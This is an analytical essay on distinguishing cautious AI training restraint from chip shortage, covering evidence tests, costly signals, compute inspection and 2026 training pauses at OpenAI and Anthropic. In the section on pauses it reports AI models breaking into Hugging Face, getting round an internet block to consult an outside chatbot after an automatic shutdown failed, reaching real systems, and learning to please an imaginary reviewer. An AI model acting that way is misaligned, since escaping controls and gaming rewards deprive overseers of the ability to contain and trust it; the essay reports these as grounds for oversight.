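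Most orders reveal less, because chips have many uses. The 3 million graphics cards cost less than $12,000 each and are probably for running models, since Beijing wants to save the H200s for training. A company could buy all 3 million cards and never train a larger model. Tencent's spending is also ambiguous. Lau said the infrastructure could be used to train new generations of models and to generate output for customers, but he did not say how much money would go to each. A cautious company would also need chips to serve its users and test its models, so from outside, its efforts to get them would look the same as any other company's.

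An order for chips also doesn't show at what scale a company would stop. Lantern, the invented developer, has a private limit of 10^26 FLOP and enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25. It would raise money, lobby for import permits and pay three times the normal price for servers, and so would Harbour, which has no such limit. Their orders would begin to differ only when Lantern had enough chips for a run of 10^26, and even then Lantern might keep buying chips for its customers.

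Large chip purchases are some evidence of what a developer will do later, because they make it harder to stop training. A company that has spent tens of billions on chips, and has told investors it will use them to train new generations of models, will find it harder to leave them idle when its safety team objects. A board that expected to stop soon would have reason to rent chips rather than buy them, or to buy chips better suited to serving customers. Chinese companies have rented many chips abroad, but export controls and Beijing's import policy are enough to explain that without any plan to stop.

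## Which evidence would tell caution from shortage?

Of two invented developers, Lantern has a private safety limit and Harbour has none. An observer cannot tell them apart by their chip orders, and needs evidence that Lantern would probably produce and Harbour probably would not. Political scientists have classified evidence by this property to study single cases, where there are too few examples for statistics.

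### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing uses documents, dates and testimony to reconstruct the steps that led to one outcome. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes tests that differ in what a pass or a failure proves. In a hoop test, the observer looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. For example, a murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, so a suspect who was abroad is innocent. Being in town doesn't make a suspect guilty, since thousands of other people were there too. In a smoking-gun test, the observer looks for evidence that would nearly prove the explanation, such as a witness who saw the suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun. The lack of such a witness hardly clears the suspect, because most murderers avoid being seen.

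If caution kept a training run small, somebody with authority over the run must have considered danger before fixing its size. This is a hoop test, because a company that fails it cannot have held back out of caution, but one that passes may still have had too few chips. A smoking gun would be a record showing that safety concerns limited the run, such as board minutes showing that Redleaf, an invented Shanghai company, ended a ninety-day run on day fifteen because of its safety team's report. Few companies would let outsiders see such minutes, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence against caution.

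Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that DeepSeek's models were as big as its resources allowed, which comes close to ruling out the claim that the company limited their size out of fear.

Van Evera also describes evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out the others, such as a clear recording of the murder, which would convict one suspect and clear the rest. He calls evidence that does neither a "straw in the wind". Most public statements by Chinese companies about responsible AI are straws in the wind, because a company might make them whatever its motive.

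### How far one observation should move an estimate

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the developer is cautious as if it is not. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent probability that caution kept a run small, which is odds of 1 to 9. The observer updates the odds by multiplying the first number by the likelihood ratio. Evidence eight times as likely under caution changes the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47 per cent. Evidence only 1.2 times as likely changes them to 1.2 to 9, or about 12 per cent.

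The table applies this rule to a hoop and a smoking gun, with invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if cautious | Chance if not | Estimate if found | Estimate if looked for and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff considered danger before the run (hoop) | 96% | 80% | 12% | 2% |
| Minutes record that danger ended the run (smoking gun) | 16% | 2% | 47% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the observer searched where the evidence would have been. Finding no discussion of danger would be strong evidence against deliberate caution if the observer had searched a company's complete files, but much weaker evidence if they had searched only its website.

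Weak pieces of evidence can add up only if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each 1.2 times likelier under caution, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 6.2, which raises the estimated probability of caution from 10 to about 41 per cent. If all ten repeat a single company statement, the estimate should rise only to about 12 per cent. News sites in China, Brazil, Russia and Bulgaria reported DeepSeek's December policy on dangerous models, but their articles together count as one piece of evidence about DeepSeek.

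Overlap can be harder to spot when the pieces of evidence look different. A company might publish a safety policy, hire a safety researcher and send its founder to an international conference, all because it wants European customers. The hiring and the conference add little evidence of caution beyond the policy if a company that had published such a policy without fearing its models would be quite likely to do both.

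Comparing caution with everything else at once can also mislead. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 60 per cent to shortage, 15 to efficiency, 10 to caution, and 15 to control by the state or for commercial gain. The developer then removes one dangerous skill from its model. The observer thinks this had a 40 per cent chance of happening under caution, the same chance under control, because officials might have demanded it, and only a 2 per cent chance under shortage or efficiency. Although the removal is twenty times likelier under caution than under shortage, control becomes the most probable explanation at about 52 per cent, with caution at about 35 and shortage at about 10.

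### Signals that cost something

A government cannot convince a rival that it is willing to fight just by saying so, because a bluffing government would say the same. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal a government can send instead. It sinks costs when it takes a step it must pay for whether or not a war follows, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that will harm it badly only if it backs down.

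An AI developer can signal caution by sinking costs, which means delaying a model it could have finished, or by tying its hands, which means publishing a limit in advance and giving somebody else the power to enforce it. Either signal is informative only if a developer unconcerned about danger would not find it worth sending. Suppose a delay would cost each of two hypothetical developers, Lantern and Harbour, $300 million, and looking responsible is worth $200 million to each in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Lantern's board also values the reduction in danger at $150 million. Lantern delays because the delay is worth $350 million to it, and Harbour doesn't because the delay is worth only $200 million. If looking responsible were worth $400 million, both would delay, and the delay would no longer show which developer was concerned about danger.

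Some signals of caution are weak evidence when a developer is short of chips. A developer that can reach only 3 × 10^25 FLOP gives up nothing by promising never to exceed 10^26. The promise starts to constrain the developer as its chip supply approaches the limit, so it matters when a company makes the promise and what it does once it has enough chips to exceed the limit.

Companies can also withdraw commitments that bind them. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still contained a similar rule when the company needed it. If a model under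 development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, so the rule binds the company only loosely.

### What a visible pause looks like

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed parts of their training and gave reasons other than a lack of chips. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage after pre-training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes.

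| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test; later tests could not rule out Critical cyber skills in its Astra model | RL on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs |
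| Anthropic, August | Its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks; outside cyber tests of unreleased models | A monitor that blocks escape attempts; for some environments, review by a person |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training got round an internet block and consulted an outside chatbot | RL and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Training without live internet access |
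| Anthropic, from November | No particular incident | The start of pre-training for the next model, for at least six weeks | Enough progress on security and behaviour by January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company moved its safety work into the new secure environments first and kept many other Astra tasks on hold until they met the new standard. It estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models used. A company whose run had merely crashed would have had no reason to give safety work priority.

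OpenAI set its own rules for resuming training and judged for itself that it had met them. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the model's behaviour within fifteen minutes during the September incident, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet.

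Most of these pauses would not show up in an estimate of training compute, because stopping a run for two weeks and then finishing it leaves its total FLOP unchanged. Anthropic's August pause was also absent from the news at first. On 14 August the company said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and four days later OpenAI announced its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two as publicly diverging. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. A Chinese developer could have done the same in 2026 without outsiders noticing, but this isn't evidence that one did.

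Anthropic also disclosed two interventions from before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to please an imaginary reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. Neither step brought the company immediate publicity, because nobody outside was watching. But a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, so a developer with no fear of catastrophe might have discarded those three days too.

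#### Doubts about the motive

Both companies were preparing to go public in the summer of 2026. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and hoping to set the terms of their own oversight, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the US vice president as saying that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate but told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping staff is a business reason to pause, but here it depends on the staff being afraid.

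Government pressure is also hard to rule out. A White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra, but both companies were facing a federal pre-release review of new models, and the details of that review were not public. Because the review took place before release, it explains a late release better than a pause in training.

Anthropic's November delay shows how hard it is to establish how much a developer gives up by signalling caution. Amodei (2026) announced the six-week delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called it substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so its investors evidently did not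 think that the news as a whole had hurt them.

The rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing, because the same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other companies. That passage attracted attention, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also kept running smaller experiments, so its chips were not idle.

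In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that aren't obvious. That seems fair. The pauses that followed an incident are easier to attribute to caution than the November delay, because their timing and targets fit the danger the company had just seen. OpenAI probably would not have stopped tasks that could run code or reach the internet if its agents had never broken into anything.

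### Seven observations to look for

The American cases show what to look for in China. In the table, "control" means that a developer holds back a model because officials want it to, or because it wants to charge for the model or keep it from rivals.

| Observation | Shortage | Efficiency | Caution | Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer stops a run while chips stand available | Unlikely, since it would use them | Possible, if results stop improving | Likely | Possible, if officials intervene | No known Chinese case |
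| A developer stays well below its own ceiling | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possible, if customers get the chips | Unknown, because outsiders don't know the ceilings |
| A developer cuts one dangerous skill and leaves the rest | Unlikely, since this saves few chips | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, if a rule names the skill | Reported for Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Restraint follows a test result, with no new rule in prospect | Coincidence | Coincidence | Likely | Unlikely | Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights comes closest |
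| Developers with equal chips act differently | Unlikely | Possible, if their customers differ | Likely, if their boards differ | Possible, if their business models differ | Untested |
| A developer spends much of its compute on safety testing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, if the law requires tests | No public figure for any Chinese developer |
| Private statements about danger match public ones | Unlikely; private talk would be about chips | Unlikely; it would be about cost | Likely | Unlikely; it would be about rules or revenue | DeepSeek's founder spoke to investors about chips and not about danger |

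A training run that stops while chips are available is the best evidence against shortage, if someone can confirm that the chips were free and working. But runs also stop because they fail, as DeepSeek's reportedly did on Huawei machines. What the developer does next helps to separate the causes. Developers usually try again at the same size after an engineering failure, and use more chips to serve customers after a business decision. OpenAI went on to smaller runs that tested how its models behaved, which is consistent with worry about the model itself.

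If a developer stays below a known ceiling, the observer still has to check whether it also turned down improvements that needed few chips, because an efficient developer would have accepted them.

When a developer cuts a single skill from a model, it matters whether the cut came before officials made their wishes known, because a rule about that skill would produce the same cut. Companies may learn what officials want before any public announcement. China's Commerce Ministry published its draft export rules in October 2026, but Reuters had reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also notes that developers talk to regulators informally and regularly. Z.ai's delay in August came before the draft rules but after the Reuters report. A developer that had restricted a model in the spring, right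 after a worrying test, would be a much clearer case of caution.

Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models could also slow down because American developers have slowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a benefit of slowing American companies, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, after Anthropic's delay, an observer could mistake this effect for caution.

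Two developers with equal chips and similar customers would make a good comparison, because shortage would affect them alike. It is hard to know that their chips are equal, though, because outside estimates of Chinese chip stocks omit smuggled chips and often machines abroad. Conduct can also look different merely because one company has spoken first, as with OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

Using compute for safety can be evidence of caution because a developer can't get that compute back, and the loss hurts more when it has few chips. If a company with 20,000 chips uses a tenth of them to test for dangerous skills, it gives up 2,000 chips that it badly wants for training. But the company can easily inflate this figure by counting ordinary quality checks as safety tests. An outsider would need to know which tests the chips ran and whether a bad result could have stopped the release.

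Private statements are valuable because the speaker has less reason to perform for the public. DeepSeek's policy and its founder's leaked remarks differ on loss of control, but they are seven months apart and he may have changed his mind. Minutes from the meeting that approved the policy would be a better comparison.

### Ways of getting the evidence

Disclosure by the company is the easiest evidence to obtain, but its value depends on how detailed it is. Anthropic admitted that its own reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. A Chinese developer could show similar candor by publishing the date of a decision, the capacity it had free, the test result that worried it and the name of the body that decided. This would reveal some commercial information, and admitting it had spare chips might annoy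 the officials who allocate them.

Leaks can show what people say when they don't expect it to become public, but the leaker chooses what to leave out. Outsiders may also be unable to authenticate a leaked document, as with the transcript of Liang's meeting.

Interviews can reveal why a decision was made if the interviewer speaks separately to several people who were present. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and reviewed the company's internal data in 2026, though to measure how fast the company was progressing. Evaluators with the same access at a Chinese developer could ask when the company fixed the size of a run, who objected, and how it used the chips afterwards. Employees might not answer freely in front of their managers or officials. Former employees may be more open, and ChinaTalk describes China's leading researchers as a small circle, many of whom have worked or studied abroad.

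Outside testing can reveal gaps in a finished model's skills. For example, a model might write excellent software but be oddly bad at attacking it. If the weights are open, testers can also try to train the missing skill back in. If a little extra training restores it, the developer probably suppressed it in post-training. If it stays weak, the developer more likely filtered the pre-training data, although a skill that returns slowly might simply be hard to learn. This could help show whether the developers of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro cut skills before or after the export rules.

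#### Inspecting data centres and chips

Inspectors can learn little from a distance. ChinaTalk reports that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's AI compute, because satellite pictures of a data centre show neither which chips are inside nor how busy they are. Electricity use is a rough guide. At the ten kilowatts per eight-chip server that Tom's Hardware assumes, ten thousand H200s draw about 12.5 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

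Inspectors could learn more if the chips' owner cooperated. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that examines power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 has counters, but its owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and four more years to deploy it widely, so such counters are unlikely to be common before the early 2030s. Until then, regulators depend on the figures developers report.

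*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes problems that better meters would not solve. A state might hide chips or refuse inspectors entry to military data centres. It might also claim to have deleted a dangerous model but be unable to prove it, because the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and anyone with access can copy them. Inspection is therefore much better for checking restraint in training than for checking a promise not to use a finished model.

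Inspectors with full access to Redleaf's data centre might find that ten thousand chips trained a model for fifteen days and then stopped. They could calculate the size of the run, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and date its end to the minute. They could rule out a shortage, because the chips were there, and a power failure, because the meter would have recorded one. If the machines began serving customers the next morning, the inspectors would suspect a business decision. But the logs would look the same whether the board had feared the model, an official had told the company to stop, or the engineers had decided that the model was good enough. In the three-limit formula, inspection can measure the run and the limit set by chips, but not the limits set by cost and danger, which exist only in people's plans.

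### Does the motive matter if the behaviour can be checked?

Some would say that AI agreements should work like arms treaties, whose inspectors count a government's missiles without asking why it has so few. This is sound wherever checks are reliable and breaking the limit has consequences. Barnett describes a regime in which states would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. Under such a regime, a developer that stays below the limit out of fear poses the same danger to everyone else as one that stays below it because of inspectors. Inspectors can also return every month, even if a new board changes the developer's motives.

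No such regime exists, and the most important instruments for one are years away. In the meantime, governments have to decide on export controls and negotiating positions by predicting what Chinese developers will do with more chips, which requires knowing their motives. Lantern and Harbour train identical runs while chips are scarce, so a government could predict which would stop first only by knowing their motives.

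A government's motive for accepting a compute limit would still matter once inspections began, because a limit in FLOP becomes less effective as engineers learn to do more with each operation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in about seven months to two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research as well. A government that feared the models would have its own reasons to agree, while one that had accepted the limit only because it was short of chips would have less reason to agree each time its factories improved.

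Barnett also warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand. A government that mistook its rival's shortage for caution would be slow to look for a stockpile.
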